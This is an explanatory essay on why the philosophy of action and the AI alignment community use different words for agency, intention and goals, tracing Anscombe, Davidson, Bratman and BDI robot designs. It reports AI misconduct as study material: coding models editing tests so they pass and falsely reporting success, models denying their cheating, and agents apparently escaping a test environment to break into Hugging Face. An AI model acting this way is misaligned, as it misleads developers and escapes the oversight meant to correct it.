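# Why academic philosophy of agency and the AI alignment community developed separate vocabularies

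## The two communities and their main terms

The philosophy of action studies what acting is, what makes an action intentional, and how to explain what someone did. AI alignment is the attempt to make advanced AI systems pursue what people want, and the alignment community consists of the researchers who work on it, in universities and outside them. Philosophers of action and alignment researchers both need to talk about agents and goals. Philosophers worked out most of their terms from the 1950s onwards with human beings in mind, and people worried about advanced AI began to assemble another set for machines around 2000. At the end of 2026 the two sets still differ, though they share many words.

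Philosophers of action mostly hold university posts and publish in journals and academic books. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 work and Donald Davidson's 1963 work influenced the modern debate most. These philosophers want to explain human action and, in large part, to judge it. Whether someone acted intentionally, and for what reason, matters for blame and for the law. *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* covers responsibility and autonomy as well as causation and the will.

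AI is a small topic in academic philosophy. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched PhilPapers, the discipline's main index, with more than 3.1 million entries from all periods. They found 140 papers on "AI agents" or "agentic AI" that professional philosophers had published since 2023. The search missed papers that use the term "artificial agents" instead, so the true figure is higher.

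Alignment researchers publish in preprints, conference papers and company reports, and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where members post essays and argue in the comments. Transformer's critical article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a "parallel universe for knowledge creation" in which young researchers find training, money and readers without going through journals. That description fits the forums better than it fits alignment researchers with university posts. Alignment researchers want a theory of agency that lets them predict what a machine will do in situations nobody has tried, and change the machine beforehand if they predict bad behavior. Some of these machines have not been built yet and cannot be asked for their reasons, so definitions that mention only inputs, outputs and preferences over outcomes are attractive.

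### Agents, goals, desires and rewards

Philosophers define an agent as a being with the capacity to act. Most of them tie acting to doing things intentionally, which involves the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions. AI researchers use a less demanding definition, in which an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) finds this definition in a 1999 text. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out that some AI researchers extend the word to thermostats. Newer definitions are narrower. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel require complex goal-directed actions across several domains with limited outside control, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts their wording. Their definition excludes thermostats but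 still doesn't refer to beliefs or desires.

A philosophical account published by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues in 2009 holds that a minimal agent must keep itself alive by regulating its exchange with its surroundings. Bacteria meet this condition, but artificial systems so far do not. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also attributes simple intelligence to the bacterium *E. coli*, because it swims towards glucose and so tends to get what it wants given what it senses. A commenter quotes this passage from his book *Human Compatible* in a_e_r's forum thread *What Do AI Safety Pitches Not Get About Your Field?* (2022). Russell's criterion doesn't require metabolism, so a machine could also meet it.

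Many philosophers would hesitate to use "wants" for the bacterium. They usually understand a desire as a mental state that represents the thing desired and helps to explain action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry went to the barber because he wanted a haircut and believed he could get one there. A drive can push an organism towards food without representing anything, and the bacterium may have only a drive.

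A goal is an outcome that someone or something is aiming at. A machine's designer, its user and the machine itself may each have a different goal, so it helps to specify whose is meant. Anthropic distinguished the user's goal from the system's own in a safety report that covers its model Mythos 5.1, which described some rare misbehaviour as "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal".

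In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and scoring, a reward is the number a program gives each attempt. The training procedure then changes the model so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. This doesn't require the model to have any information about the score or any desire for it. English speakers think of a reward as something a person enjoys or works for, and they easily carry that meaning over to the technical term.

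The training objective is the whole quantity that the training procedure raises or lowers. In reinforcement learning, it is typically the expected reward, E[R], where R is the reward on a single attempt. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise it. For a model learning to predict text, the objective is its prediction error, which the procedure lowers.

A utility function ranks outcomes by giving each outcome *x* a number *U(x)*, so that *U(x)* is greater than *U(y)* exactly when the agent prefers *x* to *y*. An observer can use one to describe an agent's preferences even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to the function. A reward shapes the model during training, and a desire is supposed to be a state of the agent itself. Someone who treats the three as interchangeable will conclude too quickly that a system wants whatever its trainers rewarded.

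### Three ways for vocabularies to part

Two communities may use different words for the same thing. A philosopher says that someone wants money as a means to travel, while an alignment researcher would call the money an instrumental goal. This difference matters little, and a glossary is enough to resolve it.

The two communities may also use one word for two things, which does more harm because readers have no sign that the meaning has changed. "Agent" is the clearest example. Cheong and colleagues observe that software engineers use it as a technical term for software that acts on its own, while philosophers connect agency with mental states. In a_e_r's thread, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised the same problem with "intelligence". He explained that the word can mean the cognitive abilities all humans share or the differences between individuals that IQ tests measure, and that people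 who confuse the two end up imagining a superintelligence as someone with an IQ of 900. Mistranslation, which means carrying a term's implications from one literature into another where they do not hold, happens most easily with shared words.

A concept on one side may also have no counterpart on the other. Cheong and colleagues tried to turn philosophers' concerns about AI agents into questions for software engineering and got stuck on *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which is hard to turn into a requirement, a rule or a benchmark score. Philosophy, in turn, has no counterpart to the training objective. Philosophers have written a great deal about upbringing and habit, but a child's upbringing leaves no formula to inspect.

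### One edit in two vocabularies

Suppose a developer tells a coding system to make the tests pass. Tests are short programs that run the code and check whether it returns the expected output. The system fails to fix a bug in the code. Instead, it changes the expected output in the test file to match what the faulty code returns, and reports that every test passes.

Engineers know the case well. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls it "test-oracle tampering", the oracle being whatever decides if an answer is correct. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this and related tricks by altering the tests of standard programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. No honest solution could pass, so any model that passed had violated the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. GPT-5, a leading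 model at the time, still passed 76% of one set of realistic software repairs, against 2.9% of a comparable set of short, self-contained problems. The Claude models they tested mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 often used subtler methods, such as writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer it required.

Those rates are out of date. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan put such behaviour at 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, but at 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan used different tasks, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

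The alignment term for all this is reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, explains as a model's converging in training on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Some invented numbers show the mechanism:

| Outcome | Reward in training | Developer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| System repairs the code and the tests pass | 1 | 2 |
| System fails and admits it | 0 | 1 |
| System edits the tests and they pass | 1 | 0 |

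A model gets the same reward for an honest repair as for doctoring the test, although the developer would rather it admit failure than report a false success. Training on this reward strengthens whatever behaviour passes the test, and on a hard problem doctoring the test may be easier than making the repair. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) similarly explains a related behaviour, searching for the answer instead of working it out. Nearly every model Gui tested searched the project's history and files even where no answer could leak, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak.

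An engineer can act on such an account by repairing the reward or closing the leak, but the account doesn't establish what the system took itself to be doing. The same training history fits a system that read "make the tests pass" literally, one that knew the developer wanted working code, and one that didn't take itself to be doing anything. Researchers can count cases without deciding between these possibilities. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) deliberately does this, using a definition based on the act and not on its outcome.

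A philosopher of action would start with the undecided question of whether the edit was intentionally misleading. In a stock example, someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. Davidson treats this as one act, intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar." The edit can also be described in several ways. It might be intentional as a way of making the tests pass but not as a way of misleading the developer, and whether "deception" is the right word seems to depend on whether the misleading was intentional. Cheong and colleagues list this as an open research question.

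Answering that question requires knowing whether the system has beliefs and aims at all. This is fairly easy to grant under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when doing so supports successful predictions. Realists require internal states with the right content, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, faced this problem in July 2026, when all five models it examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Even so, the institute said that the cheating did not amount to a human-like intent to deceive (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*).

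The philosophical description also keeps attention on who is responsible. Cheong and colleagues remark that "the agent decided" identifies no accountable person, and they advise teams to record who approved each change. But analyzing one edit does not show how often the system will do it again, or what change in training would stop it.

Some evidence bears on both descriptions. Zhong and colleagues varied the wording of their instructions on the short problems, but always forbade changing the tests. The loosest version also asked the model to pass the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest version and 1% under the strictest. An engineer will see an easy way to reduce cheating. A philosopher may see a sign that the model had misread an ambiguous request. That explanation is limited, because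 under similarly strict instructions GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the realistic repairs in a second set, where the altered tests contradicted one another.

Engineers sometimes need to explain an action by the reasons for it, as philosophers do. The list in *The Verification Horizon* defines test-oracle tampering by what the system changed, but it defines "evaluator-aware patching" by the system's reason: the system keeps or alters code because of how it expects the grader to behave. Evidence for that reason has to come from the system's written reasoning as well as from the altered file.

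### A thin and a richer sense of "agency"

In September 2022, a_e_r asked readers of an effective altruism forum what "pitches" for AI safety, meaning short cases for taking the risk seriously, miss about their fields. A user named mhendric answered for philosophy and chose "agency". According to mhendric, the pitches move between two senses of the word. In the thin sense, an agent can represent some model of the world, make plans and carry them out. In the richer sense, it can act on a wide variety of objects, including other agents, and can adjust its actions along the way on the basis of "goal-representations". In mhendric's view, the thin sense "does not ground worries well". The user also doubted that the word was useful with philosophers, for whom it "comes with a lot of baggage that is not relevant to AI safety".

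An argument that advanced AI could be dangerous might rest on two premises, that advanced AI systems will be agents and that agents with the wrong goals are dangerous. The first premise is easy to accept in the thin sense of "agent", and the second in the richer sense. But the argument must use the same sense in both premises. If it switches between them, it doesn't prove its conclusion, even if that conclusion is true.

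This is one person's impression, and mhendric quoted no pitch, but it has some support from inside the alignment community. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Agency is not a natural kind*, its author describes a general sense of "agent" in AI safety that combines goal-directedness with something like coherence-seeking or strategic planning, and accepts that more specific usage would probably prevent the mistaken inferences criticized in the post.

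The coding system that edits its tests is an agent in the thin sense because it has some model of the project, forms a plan and carries it out. Few people would worry about it. Other systems have since come closer to the richer sense. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. They acted on unfamiliar systems well outside the task, which is much of what mhendric's richer definition requires. The break-in alone does not show that representations of a goal guided them. Establishing that would require looking inside the models or specifying what behaviour would count as evidence of such representations.

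## Intention in philosophy and early AI, 1957–1999

Long before anyone could ask whether a language model acts on goals, philosophers were arguing about what acting on a goal requires and whether the evidence lies in an agent's inner states or its behaviour. Elizabeth Anscombe, Donald Davidson, Harry Frankfurt, Daniel Dennett and Michael Bratman each gave an influential answer to a slightly different problem. AI researchers adopted some of these answers, and by the late 1980s they were designing programs around beliefs, desires and intentions.

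### Anscombe's question and the shopping list

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe wanted to distinguish what people do intentionally from the other things they do or undergo. She argued that an action is intentional if a particular sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which the questioner wants a reason for acting. She examined how people explain their actions rather than looking for an inner event, such as an act of will, before every intentional movement.

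The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Anscombe's example of a man moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why again, he says he is pumping water, and then that he is poisoning the people in the house, because the water is poisoned and he wants them dead to bring about world peace. Each answer adds a description under which the action is intentional, and the series runs from means to ends. If the man replied that he didn't know he was pumping water, he wasn't pumping it intentionally.

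Anscombe also held that agents know what they are doing without observing it. Other people have to look to find out what someone is writing on a board, but the writer doesn't. Her shopping-list example shows how this knowledge differs from an observer's. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. If the detective writes down butter instead, the mistake is in the detective's list. An intention is like the shopper's list and a belief is like the detective's, a difference philosophers now call direction of fit.

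The coding system that rewrote a test to match its faulty code was like a shopper who puts the wrong items in the cart and then changes the list to match them. The test had been a standard for the code, but after the edit it only described what the code did.

Critics have mostly attacked Anscombe's claim about knowledge. Davidson described someone who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies and has no confidence that the tenth will be legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers who still follow Anscombe have given up some of her most ambitious claims in response. Her test is also awkward to apply to machines, since it needs a respondent who understands the question and answers honestly.

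### Davidson's causes and the nervous climber

Davidson's problem in 1963 was that a person can have several good reasons for an action and act on only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who wants a haircut and a cream soda and believes he can get either from Gus the barber. Either want, together with the matching belief, would make sense of a trip to Gus, but we can stipulate that Larry went only for the haircut. Davidson's explanation was that the wish for a haircut and its matching belief *caused* the trip, and the other pair did not. He called the first half of each pair a "pro-attitude", a term that covers valuing something or feeling obliged to do it as well as wanting it. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes have to explain the difference in some other way, a demand known as Davidson's Challenge.

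Some of Davidson's opponents thought that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that causes and effects must be logically independent, but a person cannot intentionally signal a turn without wanting or intending to signal one. Davidson replied that the logical connection is between descriptions of the cause and the effect. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things.

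The more serious problem for the theory came from an example Davidson himself published in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this causal deviance. It threatens any theory of the form "an event is an intentional action if and only if mental states S₁ … Sₙ cause it", because one can usually imagine those states causing the event in the wrong way. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

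Philosophers have proposed several repairs. One requires that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. A climber letting go on purpose would move his fingers differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and would stop if he noticed that a latch was holding it to his harness. Trembling hands would do neither. Frankfurt suggested in 1978 that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, and that it was a mistake to look only at what comes before an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution.

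Davidson's climber poses a problem for anyone who hopes to find a machine's intentions by looking inside it. Researchers might locate a state that represents some outcome and show that this state caused the outcome. The same is true of the climber, and it is not quite enough to show intention. The formal definitions of intention that AI researchers have proposed since 2018 have to deal with the same problem.

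### Desires about desires, and the intentional stance

Many animals have desires and act on them, but Frankfurt's 1971 paper on freedom of the will argued that people are distinctive because they also have desires about their desires. He imagined a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this wish to be moved by a particular desire a second-order volition. Another addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, feels the same craving and perhaps some desire to resist it, but does not care which wins. Both crave the drug and take it, so an observer who recorded only their actions, or only which drugs they wanted, would miss the difference between them.

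Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. If the addict's craving is not truly his own, it is unclear why a desire about the craving would be. Appealing to a third-order desire only raises the same question again. Little of this dispute reached AI. The programs described below have beliefs, desires and intentions, but no desires about which desires to act on.

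Dennett wanted to use words like "belief" and "desire" in a science of the mind without first settling what beliefs are made of. In a 1971 paper he described three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. Someone taking the physical stance would, in principle, predict it from the physics of the circuits. Someone taking the design stance would work it out from the program, assuming the computer runs as designed. Neither method is practical for an opponent sitting at the board, who does better to assume that the machine wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and writers on the alignment forums later borrowed it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he argued that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively.

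Larry's cream soda poses a problem for that claim. If his desires for a haircut and for soda both predict a trip to Gus, the stance seems to give no basis for choosing between them, although only one was his reason. A defender can reply that the two desires predict different things in other circumstances, since Larry would still go if Gus stopped selling soda. Some philosophers who reject Davidson's causal account of reasons argue the same way. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary eats asparagus because it is healthy and not because it is delicious, since she would have eaten it even if it tasted worse but not if it were bad for her. Davidson's followers will ask what makes such statements true, if not causes.

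### Bratman on plans

Bratman concluded that intention is a state of its own, not a combination of belief and desire. Someone who wants clean teeth and believes that only a dentist can clean them still won't go to the dentist until they intend to. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treated intentions as parts of larger plans, most of which are incomplete.

Bratman started with intentions about the future. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asks why people form them at all instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. He gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time, and people may have little of it when they need to act. They also need to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions.

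Suppose a man intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He now has to decide how to get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he already plans to see an old friend then, so he doesn't consider it. He weighs speed against cost only for the remaining options, a cab and a bus. His earlier plans determined what he had to decide and which options he would consider before he weighed any desires. For this to work, his plans must be consistent with each other and with his beliefs, and he must fill in the means in time.

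Bratman argued that intentions must also resist reconsideration. Davidson had likened an intention for the future to an "interim report" on what seems desirable at present, and on his view nothing favours keeping to the intention once the report turns out to be wrong. Bratman disagreed. He describes someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. If she deliberated again, she might choose the concert. But deliberating again takes time and can upset other arrangements, and the gain may be too small to justify it. It can therefore be reasonable to act on an intention that one would have dropped after thinking again. People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider, so Bratman judges their habits of reconsidering by how well those habits serve them in the long run.

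Sergio Tenenbaum argues that no separate state is needed, because the rules for carrying on with an action already in progress cover everything that Bratman's future-directed intentions were supposed to explain. This has some plausibility, since someone who goes out to buy milk for an omelette has, in a sense, begun making it. But AI researchers needed a component that would stop a program from reconsidering every decision, and Bratman had described what such a component should do.

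### McCarthy and the thermostat

AI researchers were already using the vocabulary of belief and desire before Bratman's book appeared. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

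McCarthy used a thermostat to show that ascribing beliefs to a machine can be legitimate without being very useful. He allowed it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about who won the battle of Waterloo or about its own beliefs. These ascriptions add little because anyone can understand a thermostat without them, and he admitted that the example was partly a provocation. Ascribing beliefs is more useful for a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. When the system won't run somebody's program, a repairer may usefully ask whether it believes that this user has just had a turn or has used up a quota. Even a repairer with the complete program may not be able to see the system's current state, and a full simulation might be a billion times too slow.

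McCarthy also wanted to keep such ascriptions from being arbitrary. Let *B(s, p)* mean that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Anyone can invent a rule *B*, so he proposed conditions for judging the whole rule:

- The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of some of the others and be as consistent as possible.
- They should change sensibly as information comes in.
- Much of the machine's behaviour should make sense as an attempt to reach its goals, given those beliefs.
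- Among rules that account for the behaviour equally well, the one that ascribes fewer beliefs is better. A stone therefore gets none.

He compared the task to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two different solutions to a fairly long message.

McCarthy thought Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities were very close to his own, but he wanted criteria for ascribing particular qualities to particular machines. He also thought Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. Almost all their beliefs concerned single positions, and no program of the time could represent the general thought that Black has a backward pawn which White might put pressure on. Davidson had argued that even complete knowledge of how an artificial man was built would not allow anyone to define his mental states physically. McCarthy replied that this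 ruled out only definitions that infer beliefs one at a time from the machine's state, and that his own conditions apply to a whole set of beliefs at once.

He had less to offer on intention. One of his several axioms was that a machine intends an action when it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He had been tempted to make this the whole definition. He noted that the philosopher David Armstrong also required a commitment to getting the action done one way or another.

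McCarthy said that his purpose differed from that of most philosophers. He wanted to design an intelligent machine, and he judged an account of belief by whether it would help him do so. A change of purpose can change what a term implies. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel 2005), a computer science thesis, explains the intentional stance by quoting McCarthy's criterion and concludes that the stance is "merely an abstraction tool". Dennett meant more than that by the stance, which he offered as an account of what it is to have beliefs, for people as well as machines.

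### A robot that knows when to stop thinking

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman and two AI researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, set out to turn his theory into a design. They began with a defect in the methods then available. A real robot has limited computing power, and the facts may change while it is calculating. Yet designers of planning programs typically assumed that the world would not change while the program planned, and decision theorists took the list of options as given and ignored the time needed to compare them.

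In their design, one component proposes ways of carrying out the robot's existing plans, and another proposes options when something in the surroundings changes. A compatibility filter then removes options that conflict with existing plans. Deliberation over the remaining options produces new intentions. The filter must use less computation than it saves, so the design allows a crude one that sometimes blocks a compatible option or lets an incompatible one through. A separate override lists the circumstances in which the robot should reconsider a plan.

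They illustrated the override with Rosie, an imaginary robot on its way to repair a computer terminal. Rosie has decided to replace the picture tube and has brought a new one.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Does that pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes, and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes, and repairs it | No, the small gain is not worth the time |
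| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes, and replaces it anyway | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | No |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would displace important work | No | Yes |

No setting of the override is right for every row. A robot that reconsiders too readily wastes time on old tubes, while one that is too slow to reconsider misses cheap repairs. The designer can only look for a good balance, given what tubes cost and how often surprises occur.

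In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simulation to test this trade-off between keeping a plan and reconsidering it. Their robot moved around a grid collecting points, which appeared, vanished and changed in value while it was planning. Georgeff described the results in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a 1999 panel discussion with Pell and colleagues. When the grid changed slowly, a robot that never revised its plans did better than one that replanned at every change, but its performance fell rapidly as the changes came faster. Georgeff concluded that a system should commit to its plans but reconsider them at crucial moments.

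Bratman came to think that people and robots might need different rules for when to reconsider a plan. His reason was an old objection to rule utilitarianism: if a rule matters only for its good results, it is superstitious to obey it when breaking it would plainly do better. Bratman accepted that this objection also applies to habits of sticking to a plan, so a reflective person should reconsider when doing so is obviously worth the trouble.

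Bratman discussed the point with a version of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon and is able to carry the intention out. By the afternoon, drinking can't affect whether the money is paid. Edward McClennen argued that a resolute person would drink, because people who stick to such plans end up richer. Bratman disagreed, but he conceded that McClennen might be right about machines. The engineer can install whichever policy does best over the long run. The engineer doesn't have to drink the toxin, and so never has to defend both the policy and the pointless act.

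This is an early sign of the two projects diverging, and it appeared in a paper by the philosopher who had done most to connect them. He used the same concept of intention for both, but thought the standard for judging when an intention should hold firm might differ between them.

### The persistent goal

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defined commitment precisely. Cohen and Levesque meant their principles both to specify artificial agents and to approximate a theory of human action. Following Bratman, they required an agent to work out how to achieve what it intends, to avoid conflicting intentions, and to be inclined to try again if it fails. The agent must believe that the intended result is possible, must not believe that it will fail, and in some circumstances must believe that it will succeed. It need not intend every side effect it expects, so someone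 can go to the dentist expecting pain without intending it.

Their central notion is the persistent goal, which the survey page *Cohen and Levesque – intention* (1994) states in words. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if and only if:

1. it has the goal that *p* eventually become true, and believes that *p* is not true now; and
2. before it drops this goal, it believes either that *p* has been achieved or that *p* never will be.

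In symbols, with BEL for what the agent believes and □¬*p* for "*p* is false from now on":

P-GOAL(*p*) = GOAL(LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(□¬*p*), ¬GOAL(LATER *p*)]

The last part means that the agent must hold one of the two beliefs before it gives up the goal. An agent intends to do an action if it has a persistent goal of having believed it was about to do the action and then done it.

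Some of the required properties follow quickly. Suppose a robot tries to push a door open and the door sticks. The robot doesn't believe that the door is open, and a single failure need not convince it that the door will never open. Neither ground for giving up applies, so the robot keeps the goal and has reason to try again.

Munindar Singh argued that the theory has other, unwelcome consequences, since its agents can't maintain several intentions at once or intend an action they have just completed. Creel explains that the second problem arises because a persistent goal must concern something the agent currently believes to be false. A robot that has just knocked on a door believes that it has knocked, so it cannot intend to knock again. Singh also objected that a theorem about when persistent goals come true seems to make them come true even if the agent doesn't try. To meet these objections,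 Creel added the agent's expectations to the definitions. The definition of intention also doesn't solve Davidson's problem of the climber, since it specifies when an agent *has* an intention and not when a movement carries one out in the right way.

### A delivery robot and a blocked corridor

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built the best-known version of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), they gave intention equal status with belief and desire and, like Bratman, denied that it reduces to them, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined intention in terms of goals and beliefs.

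*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a program that repeats a short cycle. It reads recent events, lists the options they open up, adds the ones it chooses to its intentions and carries out the next step. Then it collects new events and drops whatever it has achieved or now believes impossible. The program also has a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition for using it and a list of steps.

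Suppose a hospital robot has to take blood samples to the laboratory by three o'clock. Its beliefs include that the main corridor is open and that the service lift is working. Its library has a plan for each route.

1. The order arrives as an event. Both plans fit, and the program chooses the corridor because it is shorter. It now has an intention to deliver the samples and, under that, an intention to go by the corridor.
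2. The robot drives the first stretch. Its sensors register a barrier, and the program replaces the belief that the corridor is open with the belief that it is blocked.
3. The program drops the intention to use the corridor, because it now believes that this is impossible. It keeps the intention to deliver the samples, since the lift is still available.
4. On the next cycle the barrier is among the events. The program considers waiting for someone to move it and taking the lift. Waiting would conflict with the three o'clock deadline, so it chooses the lift.
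5. The samples arrive, and the program drops the intention to deliver them because it has succeeded.

The barrier makes the program reconsider its route but not its plan to deliver the samples. In a similar way, Bratman's appointment with his friend ruled out the limousine without making him reconsider his flight.

Rao and Georgeff let the designer choose how firmly a robot should hold to its intentions. A blindly committed robot rejects any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments, so it would keep driving toward a barrier blocking its route. A single-minded robot accepts new beliefs and gives up any intention they show to be impossible. An open-minded robot also gives up an intention when its desires change.

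The choice matters if a doctor cancels the test while the robot is in the lift. The samples have not reached the laboratory and the robot can still deliver them, so a single-minded robot has no ground for stopping and delivers samples that nobody needs. A robot with a persistent goal, as defined above, does the same. Cohen and Levesque's remedy was to let an agent hold an intention relative to a further belief or goal. The robot could intend the delivery only as long as it believes that the doctor wants it. But the designer has to think of the right condition beforehand. From 2015, alignment researchers studied a more general form of this problem under the name corrigibility, or how to build a system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

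The BDI model worked outside the laboratory. Rao and Georgeff report on OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent that set the landing order was single-minded, meaning that it kept to an order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. Classical decision theory would have required recalculating at every change in the wind. Other BDI programs diagnosed faults on the space shuttle and simulated air combat. In the combat simulator, replacing Fortran rules with plans cut the time needed to change tactics from two months to less than a day.

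Rao and Georgeff also showed how their model relates to decision theory. They began with a decision tree, which maps an agent's choices and the chance events that might follow, with a probability for each chance event and a payoff for each ending. They split the tree into possible worlds, one for each way that chance might turn out. For an aircraft, each possible wind speed gives a world that the agent believes possible. Within these worlds, the flight paths that arrive on time represent what the agent desires, and the best of those, such as the ones that use the least fuel, represent what it intends. To get a logic for cases without good numbers, they replaced the probabilities and payoffs with yes-or-no values. Researchers could therefore translate much of the BDI model into the terms of decision theory, and vice versa.

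Whether these programs really had intentions is a separate question. Georgeff wrote that, computationally, an intention may be just a set of running processes that the system can interrupt. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had complained in 1976 that his colleagues misled themselves by giving parts of their programs names like GOAL and UNDERSTAND. By the same reasoning, calling a list of steps an intention does not make it one. But the BDI designers had a better defence than most, because they chose the name for what the list did. It persisted, ruled out rival options and led the program to work out means, which is roughly what Bratman said intentions do.

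### Why the model lost ground

Georgeff and colleagues, who supported the belief-desire-intention model, granted in the introduction to their 1999 panel paper that it could seem "somewhat dated", since its principles had hardly changed since the mid-1980s. They also reported the criticism that the basic model was unsuited to systems that must learn and adapt, which were becoming more important.

Pollack didn't accept this. She distinguished Bratman's claim, that existing intentions narrow what an agent considers, from the programs people had built. She argued that the claim only has to be compatible with some theory of learning, and she saw no evidence that it wasn't. This seems right as far as the theory goes. In practice, though, much of the appeal of BDI programs depended on people writing the plans, because they could then read a plan, change it overnight and sometimes prove what the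 system would do. Learning puts some of that at risk, and Georgeff was not always in favour of it. Creel cites his example of an air-traffic control system that changes its own behaviour while running.

Training removed the need for handwritten plans. In a neural network, the training procedure sets the numbers, and nobody writes a plan library or marks off a part as the system's intentions. From the 2010s, engineers used such networks to get abilities no one had managed to write by hand, first image and speech recognition and later language use. But they could no longer look up what a system intended. If the coding system that edited its tests had been a BDI program, an engineer could have started by checking whether its listed intentions included misleading the developer, though that wouldn't have satisfied every philosopher.

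The BDI model declined but did not disappear, and the philosophy remained relevant. McCarthy had observed that ascribing mental qualities is easiest for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for those whose structure we know very incompletely, a group that now includes trained networks.

Bratman helped to design a robot's reasoning, and Cohen and Levesque turned his conditions into formulas, so neither a lack of contact nor the vagueness of philosophers' terms explains the later separation. The philosopher John Pollock wrote in *Planning Agents* that a general view of rational agents had become "enshrined" in BDI architectures. But the exchange depended heavily on Bratman, and Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge and Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires had little influence on the programs.

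Even within AI, researchers studying the same subject used different terms. Milind Tambe told the 1999 panel that researchers working on Soar, a rival design based on cognitive psychology, used the term "selected operators" for a close counterpart to intentions. The two theories seemed fully compatible to him, but each community knew so little of the other's research that he feared they would reinvent it "in different disguises".

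The shift to trained networks also can't explain why people who worried about advanced AI chose other terms. They began using those terms around 2000, when BDI systems were still in use and more than a decade before trained networks dominated the field.

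## Alignment's first terms come from utility theory, 2000–2014

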